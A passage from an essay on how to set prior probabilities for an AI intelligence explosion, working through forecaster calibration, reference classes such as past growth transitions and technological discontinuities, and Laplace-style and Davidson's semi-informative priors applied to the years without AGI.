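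How much the error matters also depends on the range. With the drug test's likelihood ratio of 19, a prior of 5% gives a posterior of 50%, and a prior of 2.5% gives 33%. That difference might change how large a precaution someone takes, and a few hundred scored forecasts could help settle which prior is closer. A prior of 1% gives 16%, whereas one in a million gives about one in 50,000. People who disagree that widely might also disagree about whether to do anything at all.

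Narayanan and Kapoor add that the log score pushes forecasters towards higher probabilities, because giving a probability of 0 to an event that then happens brings an infinite penalty. A forecaster who is unsure between several estimates does best by reporting their average, which depends mostly on the high ones. Someone equally unsure between one in 10,000 and 10% would report about 5%. For a person deciding whether to raise an alarm, though, 5% is the right number. Expected loss is proportional to the probability, so averaging the expected losses under the two estimates gives the same answer as using the average estimate.

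### Calibration without repetition

Knight described the idea behind forecasting tournaments long before they existed. One can collect many decisions that the same manufacturer has made "in all sorts of situations", even though nobody can collect many decisions like the one he now faces. This gives a record of his judgement although no situation came up twice. Tetlock's twenty-year study of forecasting is based on such records, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training in his methods improves forecasts in fields such as geopolitics.

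*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines forecasts as calibrated on a set of events if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. Someone who gives 5% to each of twenty events, 60% to each of five and 90% to each of ten is calibrated if thirteen of them happen. The events could be as different as a coup, a merger and a flood. Like a detector, a forecaster also needs some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration alone doesn't show this, since giving 50% to each of ten certain events and ten impossible ones is perfectly calibrated.

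According to Höltgen, every probability comes from a prediction method, a way of choosing some features of a situation, ignoring the rest, and turning the chosen features into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably described her as a woman with a particular gene mutation and looked up how often such women get the disease. Even the one-in-six probability for a die depends on describing the die as symmetrical. On this view, a prior for an intelligence explosion is the same sort of thing as a medical risk, but they differ in how much anyone can learn about the method behind each.

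Höltgen also proves when calibration makes probabilities a good basis for decisions. If a person's forecasts are calibrated within each group of events that matter equally to that person, then choosing the options with the highest expected value produces the highest total value. A one-off transition such as an intelligence explosion may matter far more than anything else the forecaster has predicted, which would leave it alone in its group. Calibration requires the probabilities in a group to add up to the number of events that occur. With a single event, that number is 0 or 1, so only a forecast of 0% or 100% could be calibrated. He shows that roughly equal stakes are enough, which helps if the record includes other events of similar importance. Otherwise, an excellent record gives good reason to expect a good total across ordinary decisions, but no such assurance about this one.

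### Declining to give a number

People who refuse to state a probability still have to judge how likely the event is when they recommend a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable, and why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Their best answer, in a footnote, is that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it gives no reason to think that low estimates are better founded than high ones.

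Their stronger point concerns confidence. They cite a paper by Friedman and Zeckhauser, according to which two forecasts with the same number can call for different policies, and they think forecasts of extinction from AI have weak evidence behind them and leave a wide range of reasonable opinion. This is close to Knight's separate judgement of how far to trust an estimate. A 5% forecast based on a thousand similar cases will barely move with the next observation, but if a forecaster says 5% because they are split evenly between one in 10,000 and 10%, evidence ten times as probable under the higher estimate will move them to about 9%. In the second case, it may be worth looking for such evidence before doing anything expensive.

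Forecasts that change as evidence arrives can also be useful for a unique event. In December 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The community's forecast was 34% on December 15, reached 45% by late January, and jumped to 70% on February 11, 2022, when published commentators still disagreed. Russia invaded on February 24. The example illustrates how such a forecast can help, but it is weak evidence of skill because people remember it for having turned out well.

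Anyone who gives a probability to guide policy also has to state what policy response it assumes. Another reader of the essay pointed out that the risk from a large asteroid looks small if one assumes that people would deflect it, but that this is no argument against preparing to deflect it. The prior in a warning calculation should therefore be the probability of the event if nobody responds to the warning. Forecasters who expect governments to step in will give a lower figure, and a median that combines the two kinds of answer doesn't estimate either probability.

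### Whether skill carries over to something new

The alien example works because a record of forecasting elections has nothing to do with aliens. Parts of an intelligence explosion are closer to ordinary forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a record of predicting AI milestones is evidence that someone will predict later ones well, but they worry about how the milestones are defined. When they wrote, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% probability to human-machine intelligence parity before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought a definition that narrow had little bearing on policy, which suggests that an easily scored question may not be the one a government needs answered.

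Answers to the easier questions limit how far a coherent forecaster can revise an estimate for the harder one. Suppose a sceptic gives 0.1% to an explosion by the end of 2028, and 5% to an auditor confirming a sustained, AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress by the end of 2027. A more worried forecaster gives 10% and 80%. Evidence that a person expected with probability q can multiply that person's estimate by at most 1/q. If the auditor confirms a doubling, the sceptic can go no higher than 2%, and the worried forecaster no higher than 12.5%. A sceptic who then announces 20% either had incoherent estimates beforehand or has changed the underlying view. The confirmation would also favor the worried forecaster's picture of AI progress by a factor of 16, while its absence would favor the sceptic's by a factor of nearly 5.

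This tests the two forecasters' expectations about the doubling, which is only one step towards an explosion. Suppose the worried forecaster got 10% by multiplying 80% for the doubling by 12.5% for an explosion given the doubling. Years of scored forecasts about benchmarks, spending and research speed could show whether to trust the 80%. Knight noticed that people trust someone's judgement mainly in fields where they have seen it work, and nobody has seen anyone's judgement work on what follows such a doubling. A forecaster with a perfect record up to the doubling could still have written 12.5% where 1% was right, making the estimate for the explosion more than twelve times too high.

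## Taking a base rate from comparable past transitions

The worried forecaster put the chance of an explosion at 12.5% once the pace of AI progress had doubled. One way to test that number is to look at how often changes resembling an intelligence explosion have happened before. The set of past cases used to calculate a base rate is called a reference class. In the drug test, the reference class was clearly the company's employees, because Sara is one of them. For AI, people have proposed economic revolutions, inventions and the arrival of new species, and the resulting priors can differ by factors of thousands.

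Estimating a prior from comparable past transitions takes five steps. The analyst first lists several candidate reference classes. For each class, the analyst names the feature its members share with the event in the warning, and explains why that feature should affect how often such events happen. The third step is to count the past events and the exposure, which is the amount of time, or the number of opportunities, in which one could have happened. The analyst then divides the events by the exposure to get a rate, converts it to the length of the warning window, and finally combines the results from the different classes. The arithmetic is easy, but every step involves a choice, so someone who wants a high or low answer can often get it.

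### Transitions in economic growth

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took 54 estimates of world output from two million BC onwards and fitted them with a few periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes. His preferred model has three:

| Mode | Output doubles every | Doublings of output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
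| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

Actual output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, because in this model the shift from farming to industry was still under way. Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next transition brought a similar jump, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

Hanson doesn't give a yearly probability, but his figures are enough to work one out. The feature that would justify the class is a lasting jump in the growth rate, and it has two members, the transitions to farming and to industry. The exposure could be calendar years or doublings of output. For a ten-year window, and with the drug test's likelihood ratio of 19, the two choices give:

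| Exposure | Rate | Prior for ten years | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 2 in 2 million years | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| Doublings of output, one every 15 years | 2 in about 26 doublings | 5% | 50% |

Doublings of the economy are the better choice if Hanson is right about what causes transitions. He suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that the number of chances to discover one grows with the economy. Either way, a modern decade offers far more opportunity than a decade in the Stone Age. But this theory of why transitions happen can't be derived from counting them.

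The ten-year prior also rests on only two events. Even if transitions arrive at random at a constant rate per doubling, its 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. Hanson assumes a more regular pattern, in which each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. His preferred model then puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000. Comparing industry with the growth of animal brains before humans, which went through about 16 doublings, moves the date to 2072. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he similarly wrote that the world seems "already overdue" for a transition or should expect one around 2075.

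The estimated speed of the next mode also depends on the model. A simple sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well as Hanson's preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and it gives possible doubling times from about 18 days to four years. Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 only. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold because it put the full arrival of industry about 40 years too late. He concluded that the estimates of timing, which a prior for a particular window depends on, were less reliable than those of growth rates.

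In the abstract of a later version, Hanson (2000) claimed only that the record "weakly suggests" a much faster growth mode within a century. According to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, there is no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any pattern, although extrapolating them is still a reasonable best guess.

The 5% in the table is a prior for a new growth mode, which could begin without an intelligence explosion. Hanson thinks that machines able to do most mental tasks as well as people would be enough to start a new growth mode, however slowly the machines themselves improved. An intelligence explosion could also happen without a new growth mode, since AI progress could speed up enormously without the rest of the economy keeping pace. Using the 5% for an intelligence explosion therefore requires a further judgement about how often the two occur together.

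### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any single thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, each of which may have a different frequency. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, proposed the best-known way to choose among them, which is to take the narrowest class for which "suitable statistics" exist. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) quotes his rule. Kyburg's rule, which takes the smallest class with statistics, derives from Reichenbach's.

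*Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 1986) shows that narrowing a reference class eventually leaves only the event being predicted. A fan who wants to know whether the New York Mets will win their next baseball game could look at all their home games, only those in which Dwight Gooden pitched, or only those in which Keith Hernandez also batted. Each step makes the games in the class more like the next one but leaves fewer to count. The narrowest class, games identical to the next one, contains only that game, so it provides no statistics until the result is known.

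The class of transitions that resemble a one-off transition in every important respect contains no past cases, so under Reichenbach's rule the forecaster must widen the class until it contains some. The forecaster can widen it in many directions. An intelligence explosion, for example, is a change in economic growth, a consequence of an invention and the arrival of a new kind of intelligence, and none of these classes contains the others. If their base rates conflict, Kyburg's rule may give only the useless range from 0 to 1.

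A narrow class can also mislead when a forecaster has good statistics for it. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and Eric has jaundice. But Eric also belongs to a narrower class with excellent statistics, made up of jaundiced patients without hepatitis, plus Eric. Almost nobody in that class has hepatitis. Similarly, the class "technologies that caused no explosion, plus AI" has an explosion frequency close to zero. Kyburg rules out many classes that join unlike groups with an "or", but he accepted that this doesn't fully solve the problem. His restriction can also discard useful information. For example, Tay-Sachs disease occurs in 2% of babies in two populations combined, and a doctor who knows only the combined figure would want to use it.

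A class may also be too narrow to be informative. Bacchus and colleagues imagine someone who knows that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but only that between 0% and 99% of magpies do. The figure for birds is more useful for judging whether a particular magpie chirps, and Kyburg's rules allow its use. Hanson's class of growth transitions has a somewhat similar problem, with only two members and an interval from 0.6% to 17%.

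Changing the interpretation of probability may not remove the need to choose a reference class. Frequentists need one, and Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations also have a reference class problem. Other versions avoid it, such as a subjectivism that accepts any coherent prior, but he calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's actions. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) accepts Hájek's argument and locates the difficulty in deciding which objective considerations should constrain a person's beliefs.

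According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone predicting thousands of individual cases at once, although they can't solve it for any one of them. That is enough for an insurer, but not for someone judging a warning of an intelligence explosion, who has only one case to predict.

### Jumps in technology

Past technologies offer more cases to compare than past growth modes do. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in technological progress to help judge whether AI might make one. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a moderate discontinuity as a single step worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and a large one as a step worth at least 100 years. Of the 38 trends the group examined, 20 had at least a moderate discontinuity and 15 had a large one. Ten events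 produced a large discontinuity that was also "robust", meaning it clearly broke with the earlier trend. The examples in *Cases of discontinuous technological progress* include the Pyramid of Djoser, for the height of structures, and the transatlantic telegraphs of 1858 and 1866, for the speed of sending a short message across the ocean.

The share of 20 out of 38, or 53%, is a poor estimate of the probability that a technology will jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* explains that AI Impacts started with technologies people had suggested as possibly discontinuous, then dropped the weaker candidates. A separate count in the same article found 12 "big" discontinuities among 50 technologies. If a third of those 12 proved large and robust on closer study, the share would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and the article suggests that even this may be too high.

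The unit of counting also matters. The 38 trends had 88 discontinuities, but only 63 separate events caused them. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace notes that anyone can define as many similar trends as they like. For example, one new ship might break records for length, weight and volume. She therefore counts events to get an absolute number, and treats the number of trends as meaningful only as a fraction of all the trends examined.

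The 53% and 8% figures are shares of technologies with a jump somewhere in their recorded history, and some of those histories are very long, so neither figure is a probability for a particular period. If the average record covered 150 years, a share of 8% would mean about 0.06% a year, or 0.17% for a three-year window. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 19 would raise the three-year figure to about 3%. Putting 8% straight into Bayes' rule would give 62%.

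The class also lacks the feedback that people who warn of an intelligence explosion care about. The explosion that Chan and colleagues worry about continues because better AI speeds up the next round of research, and a telegraph cable had no comparable effect on the next cable. A single step worth ten years of progress might fit the phrase "years of advances in months", but progress could return to its old pace the next day.

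### Classes for an AI catastrophe

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made the broadest collection of classes, for the risk that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes human extinction. He asked how often new species have wiped out others, how often other suggested threats to humanity might succeed, how often threatening inventions have turned out to be fatal, how dangerous AI incidents have been so far, and how often products have serious defects. Within each class he averaged several estimates in two ways, and he then averaged the classes, giving most weight to the one about species. His estimates of the risk over fifty years include:

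| Class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious product defects | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Other suggested causes of extinction | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All his classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.032% |

(For AI incidents, which the table leaves out, he reports a geometric mean of 0.14% and a maximum of 0.10%. Both can't be right, and he calls the fit of that class poor anyway.)

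The base rate for the species class depends heavily on which species it includes. About half of all species of large animals died out shortly after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if humans are the only relevant case. But Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by any of the other seven species of great ape, so the average for great apes, including humans, is 6.25%. Among all 450 or so primate species, it is 0.11%. The fossil record can't be used to determine whether superhuman AI should be grouped with humans alone, with great apes or with all primates.

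Inventions raise a different difficulty, because no invention has ever caused human extinction. A count of zero can't give a useful rate by itself, so the estimates for that class, which run from 0.6% to 6.3%, owe a great deal to the prior that he assumed. (Tom Davidson, in his work on when AI will arrive, uses reference classes for a narrower purpose, to set the chance of success on a first trial.)

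Freitas-Groff concludes that reasonable choices give priors for extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 19 would raise the lower figure to about 0.2% and the upper one to about 79%. His two overall averages, 0.032% and 3.75%, come from the same classes, but the same alarm would raise them to 0.6% and 43%. He calls the exercise rough and doesn't recommend treating the numbers as final.

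People could survive an intelligence explosion, and AI could in principle kill everyone without one. His extinction estimates therefore can't serve as priors for an explosion, and a likelihood ratio estimated for an explosion can't be used to update them. The estimates mostly cover the fifty years after superhuman AI appears, so reading them as the risk by 2070 assumes that superhuman AI will appear very soon.

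Another of his classes is closer to the running example. He asked what share of the inventions that looked as if they might transform society actually did, and the answers ranged from about 1% to 18%. Even here, he had to judge which inventions had looked that important beforehand and which had lived up to it. Many of the inventions that did transform society took decades to do so, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

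### The dispute over the outside view

Freitas-Groff justifies using reference classes by citing research on forecasting. Someone who takes the inside view of a project reasons from its own plan and circumstances, while someone who takes the outside view starts from how similar projects turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended starting from similar cases, and Bent Flyvbjerg later turned this into a procedure for forecasting the cost of large construction projects. In a 1993 essay that Freitas-Groff quotes, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote that, when both are applied with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate".

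Eliezer Yudkowsky describes some of the evidence in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. People asked to plan their Christmas shopping in detail expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only when they expected to finish, said four days before on average. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked, they said this was when they usually finished.

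Yudkowsky accepts these results but thinks they have little bearing on self-improving AI. The students had written many essays, and the next one differed from the earlier ones no more than those differed from one another. Growth modes differ from one another, and from self-improving AI, far more than the essays did. He prefers to reason about causes, even if the resulting predictions are weak and vague.

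Hanson replied in the comments that he had never meant his extrapolation to end the argument, and that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He cares whether a forecaster's concepts are well grounded and have a good record. Yudkowsky answered that the better test is to list the underlying events without labels such as "growth mode" or "singularity" and see how much they still seem to imply about the future. This test is useful for any reference class. For example, the fact that world output used to double every 900 years and now doubles every 15 suggests that growth rates can change enormously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one company will compress three years of AI progress into twelve months before the end of 2028.

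The evidence on essays and shopping also supports only the method of counting how similar cases turned out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, has complained that people now use "outside view" for many different methods, including extrapolating a trend and deferring to experts, and so treat evidence for counting similar cases as if it supported the others. Much of Hanson's paper extrapolates a pattern across three or four modes. That may still be a good way to think about the next mode, but the evidence on essays and shopping doesn't show that it is.

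A more serious objection is that people choose the class that gives the answer they already believe. Yudkowsky calls the resulting dispute "reference class tennis". One participant in the debate had classed the singularity with prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Hanson classed it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence, and would predict a break with everything before. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that their class was obviously the right one. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all such classes for extinction from AI, and could add this objection to their reasons.

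Freitas-Groff thinks the objection is informative but not fatal, because some classes are more plausible than others. Comparing them, he argues, shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low number. In his results, worry about AI depends heavily on how much one trusts the comparison with humans and other animals. That is a fair defence of publishing the whole list, but it doesn't help someone who needs a single prior.

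### Combining the classes

Bacchus and colleagues argue that a forecaster facing conflicting reference classes should combine them instead of declining to give an estimate. Their example is Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. About 15% of people with high cholesterol get heart disease, as do 9% of heavy smokers, but there are no figures for people with both. For such cases, Loui gives a formula based on a kind of independence assumption, which combines rates x and y into xy/(1 − x − y + 2xy).

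For Fred the formula gives 1.7%, which is lower than either rate, even though both habits raise his risk. This happens because the formula assumes a base rate of 50%, so any lower rate counts as evidence against the event. That assumption is sensible for baseball teams, which win about half their games, but not for heart disease. If 5% of all people get heart disease and the two risk factors are independent among both the sick and the healthy, the correct answer is about 25%. We can correct the formula for Fred by looking up the rate for the whole population, but we don't have that rate for a one-off transition.

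Averaging the rates from several reference classes also involves hidden assumptions. If one class has a rate of 10% and another 0.01%, their arithmetic mean is about 5%, and their geometric mean, which Freitas-Groff calculates from the odds, is about 0.3%. Adding a near copy of the lower class reduces the arithmetic mean to about 3.3% and the geometric mean to 0.1%. Whoever proposes the highest class has the most influence on the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean is influenced most by whoever proposes the lowest. A single class with a rate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest value, and the result then depends on that value.

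The arithmetic mean is the better choice for someone deciding whether to raise an alarm, provided that the classes are competing estimates of the same rate and each weight is the probability that the estimate is right. The reason is again that expected loss is proportional to the probability. But the weights then matter as much as the rates. A class with a rate of 50% and a tenth of the weight keeps the prior at 5% or higher, however low the other rates are.

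The rules that limit a forecaster's freedom are set before anyone has seen the result. A forecaster can fix the classes, weights and method of averaging in advance, and give near-duplicate classes less weight, as Freitas-Groff does. Membership in a class can be defined so that a stranger could apply the definition and would find the failures as well as the successes, which would have avoided the bias in AI Impacts' sample. The forecaster can also publish the prior again with each class left out in turn. If dropping the comparison with extinct animals cuts the prior by a factor of ten, readers know that this comparison is the one to debate.

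A forecaster can also test a method on the past, as Hanson did by pretending it was 1900. His preferred model did worse in that test, and he reported the result anyway. The same test is hard to run on the transitions themselves. An economist at the end of the farming era would have had one earlier change in growth rate to learn from, or perhaps two if the growth of animal brains counts, and would have had to guess that such changes were a useful reference class.

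## Taking a base rate from the years in which nothing happened

No intelligence explosion has ever happened, so its observed frequency is zero, which is useless as a prior. But the years without one are still evidence. AI research is usually said to have begun with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which gives 70 such years by 2026. With a 20% chance each year, an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have happened by now.

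The hazard rate is the chance that an event will happen in the next period if it hasn't happened yet. Statisticians use it instead of the frequency because it can be very small without being zero.

### From a hazard rate to a probability

Suppose that the hazard is a known constant, h per year. The probability of one quiet year is 1 − h, and the probability of t quiet years in a row is (1 − h)ᵗ, so

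P(event within t years) = 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

If the event can happen at any moment, we can divide the year into ever smaller intervals, and the formula for the probability of the event within t years becomes 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the hazard rate per year. For small hazards, this gives nearly the same result as the yearly formula.

In practice nobody knows the hazard. An analyst in 1956 might think it equally likely to be 5% or 0.5% a year. The first would give a 40% chance of the event within ten years and the second about 5%, so the analyst's probability is the average, 22.5%. Seventy years then pass without the event, which had a probability of about 3% under the higher hazard and 70% under the lower one. By Bayes' rule, the analyst's probability that the higher hazard is correct falls from 50% to less than 4%. The probability of the event in the next ten years falls to about 6% because the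 analyst's estimate of the hazard has changed, although the hazard itself has stayed constant.

The same reasoning works when the analyst spreads belief over every possible hazard instead of two. If the spread follows a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for unknown rates, then after T quiet years the answer takes a simple form:

P(event within t more years) = 1 − ((b + T)/(b + T + t))ᵃ

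The number a acts like a count of events the analyst pretends to have seen before the record began, and b acts like the number of years spent watching for them. With no real events in the record, the answer depends heavily on these two invented quantities.

### Several estimates from one record

The oldest estimator comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has always risen so far. He assumed that each day is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. After n trials in which an event has never happened, his rule of succession gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial. For 70 quiet years, that is 1/72, or 1.4%, for the coming year. Each further quiet year lowers the figure slightly, so the chance of ten more quiet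 years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81. The probability of an explosion within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on the unit of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want the probability of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 67%. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 52%. They disagree because they unknowingly started from different beliefs. Before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a probability of one in two, and the second gave it one in eleven.

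To remove the dependence on the unit of time, Sevilla and Erdil treat time as continuous and look for a prior on λ that stays the same whether we measure in days or decades. Only a prior proportional to 1/λ does so. It works well once there has been at least one event, but with none it puts so much weight on hazards near zero that it gives the event zero probability. They therefore add one virtual event, which gives the same answer as Laplace's rule with infinitely short trials. After T years without an event, the probability of t more is then T/(T + t). For our 70-year record, the probability of ten more years without an explosion is 70/80, so the probability of an explosion in that time is 12.5%. Counting in decades would have given 11.1%. The choice of unit makes little difference after 70 years but a large one after ten.

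The statistician Harold Jeffreys's prior for a rate λ is proportional to 1/√λ, which amounts to assuming half a virtual event instead of a whole one. The probability of ten more quiet years becomes √(70/80), so the probability of an explosion in that time is about 6.5%. Nothing in the record favors half an event over one, although the choice nearly halves the estimated probability of an explosion.

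| Estimator | a (virtual events) | b (virtual years) | Explosion within ten years | After an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, yearly trials | 1 | 1 | 12.3% | 73% |
| Time-invariant Laplace | 1 | 0 | 12.5% | 73% |
| Jeffreys prior for a rate | ½ | 0 | 6.5% | 57% |
| Davidson, first-trial probability 1/300 | 1 | 299 | 2.6% | 34% |

The last row belongs to a method discussed below. (The last column assumes that the alarm refers to the same ten years and keeps its ratio of 19 over that window.)

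The estimators agree more closely when the record contains more events. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile between mid-2022 and 2030. Using only the last three such earthquakes, their prior gives 62% and Laplace's rule, applied month by month, gives 76%. Using the last 14, their prior gives 56% and Laplace's rule, applied year by year, gives about 60%. When the record contains no events, the choice of estimator can change the answer by a factor of nearly five.

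The rule of three needs no prior, but it gives an upper bound on the hazard, not an estimate of it. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, derives it by solving (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05 for θ, the hazard at which n quiet trials in a row have a 5% chance of occurring. For small θ the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Seventy quiet years therefore give an upper bound of 3/70, or about 4.3% a year. At any higher hazard, seventy quiet years would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

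The 4.3% figure is the highest annual hazard that is reasonably consistent with the record, so it would be a mistake to use it in Bayes' rule as the prior for next year. A hazard of one in a million fits the record even better. Sustained for ten years, 4.3% a year would mean a probability of about 35%, so the bound rules out very little that people actually dispute. It also assumes that the analyst picked one event in advance. If the bounds must hold simultaneously for 20 different unprecedented events, each has to be higher. Painsky gives −ln(0.05/20)/n, or about 8.6% a year for each event.

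### Davidson's semi-informative prior

Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so applying it in 1956 would have given a 50% probability of human-level AI within a year and 91% within ten. Davidson (2021) argues in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that this high starting estimate still inflates the answer decades later, because the rule lowers its estimate only for the failures so far. People in 1956 already had another reason for doubt, since they knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson's later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, points out that the rule would have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003, a 50% chance of collapsing within its first year.

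Davidson estimates when someone will build AGI, by which he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. His method takes four inputs. The first-trial probability f is the chance of success on the first attempt. The number of virtual successes v sets how strongly each failure counts. The regime start-time is the date from which failures count at all, and the trial definition fixes how much time or effort makes one attempt. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

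1 / (1/f + n/v)

His central value for f is 1/300 per calendar year, and he mostly uses one virtual success. After 70 years without success, the probability is then 1/370 for the next year and 10/379, or 2.6%, for the next ten years. This is a prior for AGI. Using it for an intelligence explosion assumes that an explosion is about as hard to bring about as AGI, which people can reasonably dispute in either direction. AI that automates research might arrive before AI that can do everything else, or it might speed up progress only slightly.

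The first-trial probability matters most, so Davidson uses four reference classes to choose it. He considers the most relevant class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but he chose them from fields that succeeded, and he tries to correct for that. This class suggests a value from 1/3000 to 1/50. Transformative technologies have been rare, which suggests a value below about 1/130. If the method gave every ambitious project of 2020 a high chance, it would predict implausibly many breakthroughs, so he prefers to stay below 1/100. Mathematical conjectures, the least relevant class but the one with the best data, suggest about 1/170. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

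Summaries of Davidson's work can mislabel his estimates, so anyone using one should check what each number refers to. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but 4% is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 when each calendar year counts as one trial. Using 4% as the first-trial probability in the formula would raise our ten-year prior from 2.6% to 9.6%.

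The next table applies the formula with different first-trial probabilities to the same 70 quiet years.

| First-trial probability | Event within ten years, as seen in 1956 | Probability of 70 quiet years | Event within ten years, as seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 41% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 81% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 93% | 0.9% |

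Years without the event are strong evidence against the view that it would come soon, but almost none against the view that it would take much longer. A sceptic can use seven decades without AGI to refute the top row, but the probability in the bottom row was low from the start. Davidson likewise concludes that, in his framework, a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from believing, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

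The middle column can also be used to update one's confidence in each rule. Someone who was equally confident in the first and fourth rows in 1956 should by now put 98% of that confidence on the fourth, because it made the years without AGI 58 times more probable. Davidson calls this updating a hyperprior, meaning a prior over rules. He also gives some weight to the possibility that AGI will never come, which every rule in the table excludes if people keep trying forever. If an analyst had put 20% on impossibility in 1956, the ten-year figure would fall only from 2.6% to 2.0% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, but from 12% to 0.7% with Laplace's rule. The drop is larger with Laplace's rule because it made early success very likely, so the years without success shift much more weight to impossibility.

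The other inputs matter less when f is small. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the estimate from 2.6% to about 2.2%. Starting the count in 2020 instead of 1956 raises it to 3.2%. The same change would raise the time-invariant Laplace rule's estimate from 12.5% to 62.5%, because only six years without AGI would be counted. Davidson also tries starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. If every ancient year counted as much as a modern one, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall to about 0.2%. Weighting years by population, economic growth or technical progress makes those seven millennia equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years, which brings the estimate back to about 3%.

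### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and computing power than a year in 1960, so Davidson also defines trials by effort. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American researchers, would give the same forecast as the calendar version. For AI research he uses 11% a year, based on the growth in published papers, so each calendar year contains more trials and the forecast rises.

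In the other version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. To set its first-trial probability, he has to estimate how increases in research compare with increases in computation. One approach uses an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. From this he estimates that doubling accumulated research is equivalent to about five doublings of computation. Another approach uses rough estimates of the computation in a human lifetime or in the whole of evolution. He also has to guess future spending, and he gives equal weight to a largest training run costing $100 million by 2036 and one costing $100 billion.

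His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020, were:

| Trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 25% |

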